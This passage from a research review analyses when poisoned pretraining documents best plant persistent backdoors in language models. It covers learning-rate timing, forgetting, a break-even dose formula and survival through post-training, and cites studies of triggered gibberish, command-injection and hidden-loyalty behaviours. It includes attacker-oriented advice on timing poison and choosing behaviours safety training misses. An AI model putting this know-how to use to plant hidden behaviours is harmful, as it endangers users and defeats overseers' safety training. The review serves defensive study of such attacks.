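By the earlier Hessian argument, a model should forget a backdoor slowly, because clean text rarely contains the trigger. But a fact shares words and context with much other text, so training on text about one company or city can easily disturb what the model has learned about another.

The recovery of near-trigger accuracy fits this explanation. Clean text contains many unusual names and foreign words followed by ordinary English. These examples contradict a habit of switching to German after anything odd, but not a habit of switching after one exact phrase. Under the same clean training, the same model lost the broad habit quickly and the narrow one slowly.

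Extra clean text between copies of the inserted material noticeably weakened memorised passages in one study but made little difference to a backdoor in another. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models memorised them less well in the longer runs on nearly every test. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of training data fourfold for their two smaller models, and a given number of poisoned documents worked about equally well throughout. However, the experiments used different measures, and the gibberish backdoor was well above the threshold for success, where a moderate loss of strength would be hard to see.

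The effects of outliers can last longer in other kinds of model too. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, tested how long an outsider could tell that a model had trained on a particular example. In an image classifier, examples remained detectable for longer if they were unusually hard to classify or were repeated more often in the training data.

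They also prove a result for a much simpler task, in which gradient descent estimates the average of normally distributed data. Two runs start from the same point and train on opposite examples, $v$ and $-v$, before continuing on random data. After $k$ further steps, the difference between the two distributions of possible results, measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, is at most

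$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much ordinary data varies in each direction. The bound shrinks as training continues, but it is large if $v$ lies in a direction where ordinary data hardly varies. A trigger that never appears in clean text is a natural example. The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows a backdoor to last a long time but doesn't prove that it will.

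Random strings are a closer match for a trigger, and the evidence on them points the other way. Jagielski and colleagues inserted random sequences of tokens into the training data of a 110-million-parameter language model. To measure memorisation, they ranked the true sequence among many possible ones by the model's loss. The model completely forgot the sequences within 10,000 steps, even those with many copies. But it had barely learned them. At the model's best, the true sequence typically ranked about a quarter of the way down the list of candidates, compared with halfway down for guessing. All the copies were in a single batch, so they produced only one update, whereas a successful backdoor usually builds up over many updates.

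In a speech-recognition model, training examples with 20 copies left much stronger traces, but these also faded. The examples became about 330 times harder to guess in the first 10,000 steps after the copies stopped, and after another 40,000 steps they were only slightly easier to guess than unseen examples. Rare examples can therefore still be forgotten. Long enough clean fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor almost entirely, and training that targets the backdoor's behaviour can do so much faster.

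The evidence gives only moderate support to the idea that backdoors are forgotten more slowly than facts. Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings may behave differently from the benchmark questions they studied. A direct test would plant a fact and a backdoor in the same batches, match their initial strength in log-probability and follow both through the same clean training.

### Protection from a falling learning rate

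A low learning rate weakens the updates that would erase a backdoor. Chang and colleagues found that the low learning rate explains why OLMo forgot repeated facts more slowly at the late checkpoint. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly.

Jagielski and colleagues observed the effect in an image classifier trained for 90 passes over its data, with the learning rate cut to a tenth of its previous value after 60 passes. Examples inserted just before the cut remained detectable for much longer than examples inserted just after it. The classifier trained at the low rate after seeing either group, but it had learned the earlier group at a rate ten times higher. The size of the classifier had little effect on forgetting, unlike the size of the OLMo models in the experiment with benchmark questions.

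A document's effect best survives later clean training if the model learns from it at a high learning rate and then trains at a much lower one. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, poison seen just before the decay meets this condition.

Low learning rates late in training can considerably protect a backdoor from being weakened by clean data. In OLMo 2 7B's last stage, the learning rates over about 12,000 steps add up to the equivalent of only about 1,100 steps at the peak rate. A backdoor that is still strong when the stage begins should therefore lose relatively little strength, unless the new data mix disturbs it more than ordinary web text would. The protection is far from complete, however. In the Pythia test from step 142,000, the learning rates after the poison added up to about a twenty-eighth of the total for OLMo 2's last stage, and the attack success rate (ASR) still fell.

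When poison appears later in the learning rate decay, the model learns less from it but retains more of what it learned. Halfway through a linear decay to zero, the learning rate is half what it was at the start, and the remaining rates add up to a quarter of their total from the start. If forgetting depends on the logarithm of that sum, at the rate Chang and colleagues measured for facts at their middle checkpoint, the model keeps an extra 15 percent of its original gain. By the rough fit for GPT-3.5-turbo, the attacker needs 46 percent more documents when the learning rate is halved.

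The better position depends on how much of the backdoor would survive the whole decay. If 30 percent would survive from the start of the decay, 45 percent would survive from the middle, which is just about enough to make up for the weaker learning. If 60 percent would survive from the start, 75 percent would survive from the middle, and the attacker would do better to poison just before the learning rate begins to fall. These numbers are only a rough guide because they combine a forgetting rate for facts with a learning curve for a backdoor in a different model.

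## Whether poison seen late needs fewer copies

Souly and colleagues directly tested the order of poisoned data, but only in fine-tuning. No one has run an equivalent experiment for the last stage of pretraining, but a simple formula can give an estimate from separate measurements of learning and forgetting. A recent study of ordinary documents in OLMo 2's mid-training provides a rough check on that estimate.

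### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of data: ordinary questions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request contains the trigger and gets a compliant answer. The number of refusals always equaled the number of poisoned examples. They either shuffled all the data or put the poisoned examples and refusals in one block at the start or end of the run, leaving only harmless requests in the rest. Each run used 1,000 or 10,000 examples, in batches of 32.

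At a constant learning rate, poison scattered through the run worked best. Poison at the end did about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, while poison at the start had mostly lost its effect by the end of the run. In a longer test, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero, however much poison the model had been trained on.

With small doses, the order seemed to reverse. According to the paper's text, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start but not at the end. The two settings differ only in whether the harmless fine-tuning comes before or after the poison, so the harmless fine-tuning must make the backdoor harder to learn without erasing one already learned from the same 20 examples. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the harmless data moves the weights to a point where the behaviour is harder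 to learn. As support, they note that the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in runs of 1,000 than in runs of 10,000.

One of their side tests suggests a possible explanation. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, the model refused 29 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6 percent before. If harmless data makes the model refuse more often, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to overcome a stronger tendency to refuse when the poisoned examples come last. This explanation would not apply to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish or German.

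The optimiser may also contribute, if the team used AdamW with common settings. With those settings, AdamW applies only a tenth of a gradient's effect immediately and the rest over later steps, so gradients from the last steps of a run never take full effect. At the start of a run, AdamW corrects for its running averages starting at zero, so the first gradients take full effect at once. Twenty poisoned examples and their refusals fill only one or two batches. Over two steps, the same repeated gradient would move a weight by about 0.3 learning rates at the end of a run and by at least 2 at the start. Over six steps, roughly what 100 poisoned examples fill, the figures are 1.8 and at least 6. The disadvantage of late poisoning therefore shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows, which fits the results, but this doesn't explain why longer runs made late poisoning harder.

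The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, because the paper is inconsistent about poison at the start. The caption of the chart comparing the three positions calls poison there "mostly ineffective", while the text says 20 examples suffice. Both could be true if the 20-example result was measured soon after the poisoning, but then it would not show that the backdoor survived. The paper also makes smaller errors. For the ordering results, it cites a chart that instead shows near-trigger and clean accuracy, and it equates 100,000 examples with 32,000 steps, although at a batch size of 32 they come to about 3,100 steps.

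The team then repeated the comparison with a learning rate that fell linearly from 5 × 10⁻⁵. Scattered poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end now failed, which Souly and colleagues attribute to the low rate there. A rough calculation supports this explanation. In a run of 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples and their refusals take up the last 2 percent, or roughly six steps. If the rate fell to zero, those steps together equalled about 0.06 of a step at the starting rate, compared with about 0.6 in a run of 1,000 examples. Poison at the start was again mostly ineffective, even though the falling rate should have given it some protection.

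### Why scattered poison did best

In the experiment, scattered poison worked better than poison placed at the start or at the end. If the effects of the poisoned examples simply added up, the end would be the best position at a constant learning rate, and scattered poison would come somewhere between the end and the start.

A likely reason is the number of updates that include poisoned data. In a run of 10,000 examples, 100 scattered poisoned examples fall into about 85 different batches, while the same examples grouped in a block with their refusals fill six or seven. This fits the team's hypothesis from the Pythia experiments that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

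Clean examples might also help a model learn from poison. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on number sequences written by another model picked up a hidden habit of answering in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. In one version, 5,000 or 9,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the habit, even with as many training steps as when clean data was mixed in. Adding the clean data made the model answer in German more often. One of the models, Gemma-3-4b-it, could learn the habit without clean data, but it needed more than 15,000 poisoned examples. Number sequences teach a behaviour much less directly than harmful answers do, so the finding may not apply to ordinary backdoors.

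Grouping poisoned examples in a solid block puts them at a disadvantage, but this matters little in real pretraining, where nearly every poisoned document is in a separate batch. The failure of 20 examples at the end of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence against the effectiveness of late poison. The failure under a falling learning rate is more relevant, because the rate is low near the end however the documents are spaced.

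### A break-even formula

Suppose an attacker can poison a run early, when the learning rate is $\eta_{\text{early}}$, or late, when it is $\eta_{\text{late}}$. Let $R_{\text{early}}$ and $R_{\text{late}}$ be the fractions of the backdoor's initial strength that remain at the end of pretraining. If the effects of documents add up, the numbers needed for equally strong backdoors are related by

$$\frac{N_{\text{late}}}{N_{\text{early}}} = \left(\frac{\eta_{\text{early}}}{\eta_{\text{late}}}\right)^{k} \times \frac{R_{\text{early}}}{R_{\text{late}}} .$$

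Poison seen late needs fewer documents when the result is below 1. A rough fit to the GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning runs gives an exponent $k$ of about 0.54, but the runs are compatible with values up to 0.79. Nobody has measured $k$ for a backdoor in pretraining.

Late poison can keep at most all of its strength, so $R_{\text{late}}$ cannot be more than 1. This limits how much early poison can retain before late poison loses its advantage:

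| Late learning rate as a share of the early one | Increase in documents before retention, $k$ = 0.54 | Late poison can win only if early poison keeps less than | The same limit with $k$ = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 times | 94% | 92% |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 69% | 58% |
| 10% | 3.5 times | 29% | 16% |
| 1% | 12 times | 8% | 3% |

Under a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate, like Pythia's, an attack that needs 250 documents near the peak would need about 870 near the end, before accounting for how much of the backdoor survives further training. If the late backdoor keeps 90 percent of its strength and the early one keeps 60 percent, the late attack needs 2.3 times as many documents as the early one. If the early one keeps only 13 percent, the late attack needs half as many. Thirteen percent is the share of the gain on benchmark questions that remained when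 Bordt and colleagues continued training OLMo 7B. Under this schedule, whether late poison needs fewer copies therefore depends mostly on how fast a backdoor fades over a long run.

The start of a short decay is much better for the attacker. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate is still 90 percent of its peak a tenth of the way through the decay, so the lower rate adds only about 6 percent to the number of poisoned documents needed. Almost any advantage in retention makes up for that. If an early backdoor keeps half as much of its strength as one planted at the start of the decay, the late attack needs about half as many documents. OLMo 2 7B's last stage is less favourable to the attacker, because its learning rate starts at just under a fifth of the peak.

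In the final steps of a decay to zero, the learning rate keeps shrinking, but retention can't rise above 100 percent to make up for it. The attacker needs 12 times as many documents at a hundredth of the peak rate, and more than 40 times as many at a thousandth. Bergsma and colleagues saw the same limit with ordinary data when they cycled the learning rate up and down. The finished model did no better than the baseline on the batches it had trained on when the rate was at zero.

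### A check from OLMo 2's mid-training

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured learning and forgetting throughout a real mid-training stage, using ordinary documents rather than poisoned ones. They wanted to know whether someone could tell that a model had trained on a particular text. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing 0.2 percent of the text chunks with documents of their own, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites.

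For each pair of similar documents, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which to insert and which to hold out. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without these insertions, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the insertions, apart from possible hardware differences.

By the end of the stage, the log-likelihood of a document seen once had risen by an average of 0.022 per token more than that of its held-out partner. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text, so the single exposure made the document slightly more probable under the model.

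The learning rate fell linearly to zero over 23,852 steps, and the team tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The effect of timing was large at first and had nearly vanished by the end:

| When the model saw the document | Gain per token at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

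The late documents started with about a quarter of the effect of earlier ones but kept about four times the share of it, which implies a similar final effect. Over the first 90 percent of the stage, the final effect rose slightly with later placement, by a total of about a third of the average. The latest group shows no such advantage, which suggests that the effect falls again in the last tenth, as the learning rate approaches zero.

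These figures also give a new estimate of $k$. If the insertions were spread evenly, the latest group's average learning rate was about a tenth of the earliest group's. A fall in initial gain to about a quarter then implies a $k$ of roughly 0.57, close to the value from GPT-3.5-turbo. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the next checkpoint came on average 495 steps after a document, and the early documents would have lost more of their gain by then.

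Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times and found that the gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, which also supports the assumption that the effects of individual copies add up. If a late copy has half the effect of an early one, twice as many late copies should therefore give the same gain.

The near-cancellation leads to a simple condition for linear decay. Let $x$ be the share of the decay still to come when the model sees a document. The learning rate is proportional to $x$, so the initial effect varies as $x^k$. If retention varies as $x^{-q}$, the break-even formula becomes

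$$\frac{N_{\text{late}}}{N_{\text{early}}} = \left(\frac{x_{\text{early}}}{x_{\text{late}}}\right)^{k-q}.$$

For the documents in this experiment, $k$ and $q$ were both close to 0.57, so timing made little difference. If a backdoor fades more slowly than ordinary text, its $q$ is smaller and early poison needs fewer documents. With a $q$ of 0.28, for example, an attacker would need about 1.9 times as many documents when a tenth of the decay is left as when nine tenths are left. If the backdoor fades faster than ordinary text, late poison needs fewer documents, except in the very last steps, where retention is close to its limit.

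This check is less reliable for poison because the timing results measure only what a model learned about a particular document beyond what it learned about a similar one. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more likely, by about 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on so many other papers. Training on a particular paper added only 0.023. The matched pairs remove the gain that similar documents share, but a backdoor consists mostly of that shared gain, since all the poisoned documents teach the same response and the trigger has to work in text the model has never seen. Banaei and colleagues inserted all their documents in one run, so their comparison can't measure how much each part of the stage contributed to the shared gain.

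The check also compares positions within mid-training only with each other, not with positions in the 4 trillion tokens of earlier training, when learning rates were higher but far more training was still to come.

### Near misses for a direct test

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor only during learning-rate decay or mid-training and compared the result with placing the same number of poisoned documents earlier, though a few studies come close.

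The closest study concerns a model's general behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems that behave badly or well. Some models saw these documents throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. Some saw them only in mid-training, and others only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. Each model then had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios.

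Before post-training, the models that saw the documents only late in training changed most, in both directions, although they saw about half a billion synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that saw them throughout. When the documents appeared throughout training, stories of bad behaviour raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent, and stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9 percent.

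The models trained on the documents throughout also got the same half-billion tokens in mid-training, so the comparison shows that 5 billion more tokens of the same kind, earlier in training, added nothing to the effect. It does not show that late documents are at least ten times as effective. Later training may have erased the effect of the earlier documents, or the late documents may have been enough on their own to bring the effect close to its maximum. In either case, the result is little evidence of how many documents an attacker would need near the threshold.

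Tice and colleagues also reset the learning rate at the start of mid-training, which probably increased the late documents' effect, much as placing them at the start of a short decay would. Half a billion tokens is about 1,200 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. The team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Contrary to the general pattern, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour throughout seemed to behave better as mid-training went on, even though the stories continued. There is no clear explanation for this.

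*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) compares equal doses, but in a small network and without poison. Every run had the same starting weights, 600 steps and the same 153,600 samples, with extra copies of chosen patterns placed early, evenly or late. The researchers tested each placement at four levels of forgetting with ten random seeds, for 120 runs. With forgetting, early gains faded during later training, while patterns reinforced late were stronger at the end. The stronger the forgetting, the more the timing mattered. This supports the retention half of the argument, though the effect in a language model would depend on how fast that model forgets.

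*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) tests real poison in language models trained on protein sequences, using one schedule that spreads the poison evenly and another that increases it as training goes on. The even schedule contains 117,629 poisoned samples and the rising one 11,723, although the paper describes them as differing only in where the poison is placed. Any difference in results could come from the tenfold difference in dose as easily as from timing.

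*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English language models, reports deliberately planting harmless triggers that switch the language of the output. The triggers worked well in the finished models, but the poisoned samples were spread through the whole corpus. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares attacks at different stages, but all of those stages come after pretraining.

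### The missing experiment

A direct test would train ten models, each with the same number of poisoned documents in a different tenth of pretraining, and measure the backdoor after the final step. It could follow the design of Bergsma and colleagues' experiment with blocks of code. Each poisoned document should go into a separate batch at a random position within its tenth, so that every model gets the same number of poisoned updates. Another model, with the poison scattered over the whole run, would show whether targeting a particular tenth is worthwhile.

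The test should vary the dose as well as the position. The gibberish backdoor's threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so the test needs several doses in that range and some on either side. With 1,000 documents, the attack might succeed at every position, which would hide even a threefold difference in the dose needed. The researchers should report the smallest dose that works in each tenth. They should also record the log-probability of the attacker's response alongside the attack success rate, because the success rate hides differences when it is near 0 or 100 percent.

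The test also needs more than one learning-rate schedule. A constant rate would show the effect of retention alone, while linear decay, cosine and warmup-stable-decay would add the effect of a falling rate. Measuring each backdoor just after the model trains on its documents and again at the end of training, as Banaei and colleagues did for ordinary text, would separate learning from forgetting. If the break-even formula is right, the dose needed under warmup-stable-decay should be smallest for poison placed just before or just after the decay begins. Under linear decay, the dose needed should vary little over much of the run if backdoors fade like ordinary documents, then rise steeply at the end.

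The last tenth of training needs smaller divisions, because a final stage like OLMo 2 7B's takes up only about 1 percent of the run. It should also be run twice at the same learning rates, once with ordinary web text and once with a selected mix. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the backdoor came from the learning rate or from the new data.

Testing every combination of ten positions, four schedules, five doses and three random seeds would take 600 training runs, compared with the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained. Starting each run from a clean checkpoint just before its poison would save nearly half of the computation. Planting ten backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and its own tenth of the run, would cut the number of runs to 60. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly combined ten experiments in one run. The triggers would have to swap positions between runs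 in case some are easier to learn than others, and a few runs with a single backdoor would be needed to check that learning one backdoor doesn't make the next one easier to learn.

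## Whether late poison survives post-training

An attacker needs the behaviour to last into the released model. Post-training changes the comparison between early and late poison only if it removes more of one than of the other. If $S_{\text{early}}$ and $S_{\text{late}}$ are the shares of a backdoor's strength that survive post-training, the break-even formula becomes

$$\frac{N_{\text{late}}}{N_{\text{early}}} = \left(\frac{\eta_{\text{early}}}{\eta_{\text{late}}}\right)^{k} \times \frac{R_{\text{early}}}{R_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{S_{\text{early}}}{S_{\text{late}}} .$$

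If post-training leaves the same share of an early backdoor as of a late one, it weakens the attack without changing the best time for it. But suppose late placement halves the number of documents needed by the end of pretraining, and post-training then leaves 60 percent of an early backdoor and 30 percent of a late one. In that case, the late backdoor's lower survival rate cancels its advantage.

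The logarithmic forgetting seen in clean pretraining is one reason to expect post-training to weaken a late backdoor more than an early one. Suppose a backdoor loses 10 points of attack success rate (ASR) with every tenfold increase in clean steps, and post-training does as much damage as 10,000 such steps. Post-training would then take only about 0.1 points from a backdoor planted 465,000 steps before the end of pretraining, but about 10 points from one planted 1,000 steps before the end. The later backdoor's lead over the earlier one would shrink from 27 points to 16. However, post-training data differs greatly from web text, so its content may matter more than the number of steps.

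### Backdoors that lasted through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison inserted at random positions made up 0.1 percent of the data. They then applied clean instruction tuning and preference tuning to make the models helpful and harmless.

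The researchers tested four attacks, each in its own set of models. One trigger made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its private prompt, and a third was supposed to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's answers to particular comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable.

After post-training, the gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. This attack persisted through post-training even when poison made up only 0.001 percent of the data, or about a million tokens. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did. The biased comparisons also persisted. The attack on harmful requests failed, since a safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe answers, but the poison still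 had an effect, because the trigger often made the model's text incoherent.

Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the pipeline. Their command-issuing models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 0.1 percent poison and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4B model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0 percent of prompts after instruction tuning, 91.3 percent after preference tuning and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

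The rate for single attempts is lower. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success per attempt, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 8 percent. If some prompts are easier than others, the average must be higher than that, so 8 percent is a lower bound. That is still a serious failure in a model that runs commands on people's computers.

The backdoor survived post-training better in larger models. After the full pipeline, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest, again counting the best of 32 attempts. A trigger made of a rare string of characters worked on only 10.5 percent in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues found that size had a clear effect only on the attack that reveals prompts, so larger models may not be more vulnerable to every backdoor.

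Hu and colleagues found that the attack success rate was low at the end of pretraining and rose during instruction tuning. They attribute the low rate to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the test. A comparison of early and late poison that stops at the end of pretraining could therefore miss backdoors that become visible only later.

Both teams placed the poison at random in the pretraining data and did not vary the stage at which it appeared. Their results show that post-training does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data, but they do not show whether late poison survives better than early poison.

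### Post-training that opposes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested training aimed at the backdoor's behaviour. The backdoor made their models switch from English to German, so they created a "simulated alignment" dataset of 2,000 German questions with English answers. Training on this dataset imitates safety training, with German in place of harmful output.

They first fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia 6.9B model on 52,000 ordinary instructions, then on the alignment data for 250 steps. The ASR fell almost to zero, even when they skipped the ordinary instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 alignment examples brought the ASR below 30 percent. They note that OpenAI's service may change only a small number of weights, which could make such a backdoor easier to remove than one from pretraining.

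*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a similar result for a backdoor, planted during instruction tuning, that undermined refusals of harmful requests. Clean preference tuning deactivated it, and a separate model then scored the answers similarly with and without the trigger. Preference tuning came directly after the poisoned stage, so planting the backdoor close to deployment did not protect it.

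Whether the clean data worked against the attacker's behaviour explains most of these outcomes:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Did post-training data oppose it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Zhang and colleagues | Not directly | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Attacker's command, Hu and colleagues | Not directly | 92.7% of prompts, best of 32 attempts |
| Harmful answers, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No measurable increase |
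| Switch to German, Souly and colleagues | Yes | Near zero in Pythia |
| Harmful answers, *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Yes | Deactivated |

A strong enough backdoor can apparently survive even training that opposes it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training did not remove backdoors they had planted with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. But an attacker with only a few hundred documents would do better to choose a behaviour that post-training is unlikely to address, and that choice may matter more than whether the documents appear early or late in training.

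### Safety data introduced at different times

Experiments that vary when data is introduced have used data meant to make models safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten with explanations of the risks, and harmful requests paired with refusals. For some models, a special marker also flagged harmful text. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. Before it was introduced, the models trained only on text that a filter had rated safe.

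The team tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training by accident. They generated answers with ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the model's ten most likely ones, and with safety-aware search, which follows ten possible answers at once and drops those in which the model gives a high probability to the marker for harmful text.

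| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% |
| Safety-aware search, at all three stages | 0% |
| Safety-aware search, against optimised jailbreak strings | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test is the most relevant to persistence. Starting at 60 percent was among the best choices before this fine-tuning but not after it, which suggests that behaviour learned later was easier to disturb. The paper's advice is not entirely consistent, since its general summary recommends starting at 20 to 60 percent, while the caption for the mathematics results favours 0 or 20 percent.

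An earlier start also meant more safety data. The model that started at 20 percent had 480 billion tokens of training left to learn from it, compared with 240 billion for the one that started at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues reply that the safest model was often not the one with the most safety data, so quantity can't explain everything. That is fair, but quantity could still explain the difference between these two models.

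Every model that saw safety data kept seeing it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore did not test the equivalent of an attacker poisoning only the early part of a run, after which the model trains on clean text that does not refresh the backdoor. Even the latest starting point left 40 percent of training to go, much more than a typical last stage.

### Late documents about AI behaviour

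Tice and colleagues came closer to the last stage with their synthetic documents about good and bad AI systems. Before post-training, the models that received these documents only late in training had changed most. The team then post-trained every model the same way, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs.

The good examples still had a large effect. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen them throughout training chose the harmful action in 9 percent of scenarios, and the model that had not seen them did so in 34 percent. In the comparison of stages, the rate after post-training was 13.2 percent for the model that saw good examples throughout and 15.2 percent for the one that saw them only in the last billion tokens.

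The late documents kept most of their effect, even though there was only about a tenth as much of this text. But they lost the lead they had before post-training, which would be expected if post-training removes more of a late effect than of an early one. The 2-point difference is small, and each result comes from a single training run, so it could easily be noise.

The results for bad examples matter more for poisoning, and they suggest that late placement works better for an attacker. After post-training, the model that had seen stories of bad behaviour throughout training chose harmful actions less often than the model that had seen none. Citing earlier work by Li and colleagues (2025), Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They also say that some ways of adding the stories late increased harmful choices and that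 the increase lasted through post-training, although they found no clear overall trend across stages.

The post-training may have done unusually little to counter these tendencies, because its safety data mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. It also included no reinforcement learning, so the effect of the late data might not survive the longer post-training that large developers now use.

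### Filtering before and during annealing

A developer can also remove documents at different stages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, handling the 500 billion tokens of pretraining and the 50 billion tokens of annealing separately. A strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, while a looser one sent those documents to a classifier that could approve keeping them.

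The team trained a model with each combination of the two filters and averaged its accuracy on two tests of biology knowledge:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% |
| Strict | Looser | 30.4% |
| Looser | Looser | 30.5% |
| Looser | Strict | 31.0% |

Filtering lowered the average by about 9 or 10 points, almost regardless of which stage had the stricter filter. This result is weak evidence about timing, because both filters removed most of the relevant text and no model had a filter in only one stage. O'Brien and colleagues released checkpoints from just before annealing, so another group could anneal a filtered model on unfiltered data and measure how much knowledge it gains.

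They also tried adding false information about biology during annealing, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge harder to learn later. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents, which were written independently, did not form a coherent set of false beliefs and taught the models enough about biology to guess better on the tests. Late placement alone is therefore not enough to implant a belief, although similar models changed considerably after late training on Tice and colleagues' documents about AI.

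### Why early poison might be harder to remove

Late poison may survive post-training because little of its effect is lost before post-training begins, and post-training often uses far less data than pretraining, at a low learning rate.

Early poison may be harder to remove because abilities the model learns later may come to rely on the same internal representations as the poisoned behaviour. Removing the behaviour would then mean changing more of the model. Sam and colleagues looked for this by training a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. The classifier did best when safety data had been present from the start, especially with the markers for harmful text.

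But the model with the clearest internal distinction was not the safest under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model given safety data too early may learn shallow rules, while one that already understands language can integrate the new behaviour more deeply. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the argument for early data, and they haven't tested it. Their results do show that a strong internal representation does not guarantee persistent behaviour, which is the weak point in the case for early poison.

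Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025) that language models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour learned in pretraining. This tendency may help poison survive post-training, but it doesn't imply that early poison survives better than late poison, since the last stage, when late poison is added, is also part of pretraining.

A backdoor that seems to have disappeared may also come back. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It worked at first, but quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The knowledge had apparently remained in the model. If post-training suppresses backdoors in the same way without removing them, a customer who fine-tunes the released model could bring one back by accident. A full comparison of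 early and late poison would also have to test whether backdoors return after fine-tuning.

### Triggers and dispositions

Unlike a triggered backdoor, a disposition affects how a model behaves in many situations. For example, a model with a hidden loyalty favours the interests of a particular company or government whenever it can, without telling the user. The best time to plant a disposition may differ from the best time to plant a trigger.

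Post-training data, like other clean text, will rarely contain a secret trigger, and this should protect early and late backdoors about equally. If so, $S_{\text{early}}$ and $S_{\text{late}}$ are similar for a behaviour that post-training doesn't oppose, and whichever position was more effective at the end of pretraining is still more effective in the released model. This is an inference from how the training works, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the model may forget more of the late poison.

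A disposition shows in ordinary conversations, where post-training can reinforce or weaken it and tests are more likely to find it. Instilling one may also take much more text. Tice and colleagues spread billions of tokens of bad examples through training, but before post-training these had only a modest effect, and none on topics the documents didn't cover. Their good examples did affect new topics, lowering the rate of harmful choices there from 40 to 6 percent.

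Some attacks fall between a triggered response and a general disposition. The biased comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' study needed no trigger and survived post-training, but the researchers tested the bias only with reworded prompts about pairs of products or facts that had appeared in the poison. Preferring one printer brand in a direct comparison is much narrower than promoting its maker's interests in general. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked almost as well on paths that were not in the training data, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. The model's response was still a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well.

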